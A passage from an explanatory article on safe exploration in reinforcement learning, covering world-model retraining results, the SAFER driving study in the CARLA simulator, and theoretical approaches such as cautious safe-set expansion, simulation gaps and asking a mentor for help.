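| Task | Original model | Online world modelling | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 94% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 94% |

Retraining on the planner's routes helped in one task out of three. Without replanning, it lowered the success rate in PointMaze from 24% to 14%. Yet in PushT, where the original model predicted the results of the planner's actions less accurately than those of expert actions, retraining removed this difference. Better predictions on the planner's routes were evidently not enough to make the planner succeed more often.

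The third column shows a different remedy, adversarial training. It slightly alters recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway. This makes the score smoother and easier for the planner to follow. It needs no simulator, but it doesn't justify a smaller radius because it adds no observations.

Qu and colleagues staged failures for their driving system, SAFER, in the CARLA driving simulator before its planner did any driving. The drivers were an expert policy, 13 partly trained versions of a weaker agent, and the expert with random noise or scripted mistakes added. One scripted mistake was braking late, which was triggered only if the expert could still stop in time. The team collected about 613 hours of driving with 30,566 collisions. At every step, they also recorded the action the expert policy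 would have taken and its estimate of how good the situation was.

The planner then drove for another 28 simulated hours while the team kept refitting the model to the states the planner reached. Finally, the team repeated the whole process with extra staged data, much of it on pedestrians, whom the first dataset covered poorly. The driving score below covers 76 routes with three runs each. It is the share of the route completed, reduced for collisions and traffic offences.

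| Controller | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert | 0.65 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| Planner without a collision penalty | 0.62 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| Planner with a collision penalty | 0.70 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| The same, refitted on its own driving | 0.77 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| The same, with extra staged data | 0.80 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

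Refitting the model reduced collisions, but only in towns that had contributed data. The driving score did not improve in two towns that had contributed none. Refitting only the model's predictions of movement, and not those of reward and risk, did not clearly improve the score. The last rise in the score may have been due to chance, although the reduction in offences and collisions was statistically significant.

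The staged failures may matter more than the refitting. Qu and colleagues trained DreamerV3, an existing method, on the same staged data without letting it drive, and it scored 0.82, not significantly different from SAFER's score.

The final system still had 68 collisions while moving in 228 test drives, and its model rarely predicted them. The median predicted crash probability for these collisions stayed below 2% up to impact. For recorded collisions by other drivers, the model before refitting predicted a crash with a probability above 50% in at least 95% of cases from one second before impact onward. The recorded collisions came from the training data, which explains part of the difference. Selection probably explains much of the rest, because a planner that rejects every plan with a predicted crash will have only the crashes its model failed to predict.

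### Who is exposed to the first try

Cautious expansion, simulation and supervised trials can all shrink the set for an action like C, but each relies on a different assumption about the harm of the first try.

Cautious expansion assumes that the first try is safe because it is close to something already known to be safe. Let g(s) measure the safety of a state s, with values of at least h counting as safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes a safe starting set and a limit L on how fast g can change. If data show that g is at least l at a state s′, the agent may enter a state s when

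l − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

With l = 6, L = 2 and h = 0, it may go up to 3 units beyond s′. New measurements there can extend the safe set again. The data limits hold for all states and times at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and the whole exploration is safe with at least the same probability.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also starts from a known safe set. The agent collects data wherever uncertainty exceeds a tolerance, and the paper proves that it learns the dynamics to a specified accuracy while staying safe. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, the agent alternates between finding the largest zone it can safely use and discarding models that conflict with data from that zone, so the set of possible models never grows.

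The smoothness assumption can fail, as it did when the robot pushed a box off the table. A smoother measure of safety sometimes helps. The height of the fall jumps at the edge, but the distance left to the edge shrinks by one centimetre for each centimetre pushed, so a robot that can see the edge can stop in time. Expanding in small steps also cannot reach a good action on the far side of a dangerous region.

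Simulation avoids the harm of a first real trial but relies on an accurate simulation of the action. By the triangle inequality, any gap between simulator and reality adds to the radius, and more simulated trials do not reduce that gap. Suppose C's radius is 6/√n after n simulated trials, plus a fixed gap. With a gap of 2, C beats B after ten trials. With a gap of 4, C's robust cost never falls below 9, so C never beats B. The gap is hard to measure for an action nobody has tried in reality.

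Supervised trials assume that somebody else knows how to avoid the harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose mistakes can be irreparable and which can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, the agent can bring both the share of rounds in which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor toward zero over time.

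*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the total extra risk has to approach zero, not just the risk per round. Many learning algorithms let the total loss grow like √T over T rounds, which averages only 0.01 per round for T = 10,000. That may be acceptable when the loss is money, but an extra 1% chance of catastrophe in each round makes a catastrophe practically certain over that many rounds.

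These results measure the agent's safety against the mentor's. Similarly, a driving instructor with dual controls can make a learner's first motorway trip almost as safe as the instructor's own. If the mentor has never tried C either, the mentor may give bad advice about it, and the agent would then be about as likely as the mentor to cause a disaster.
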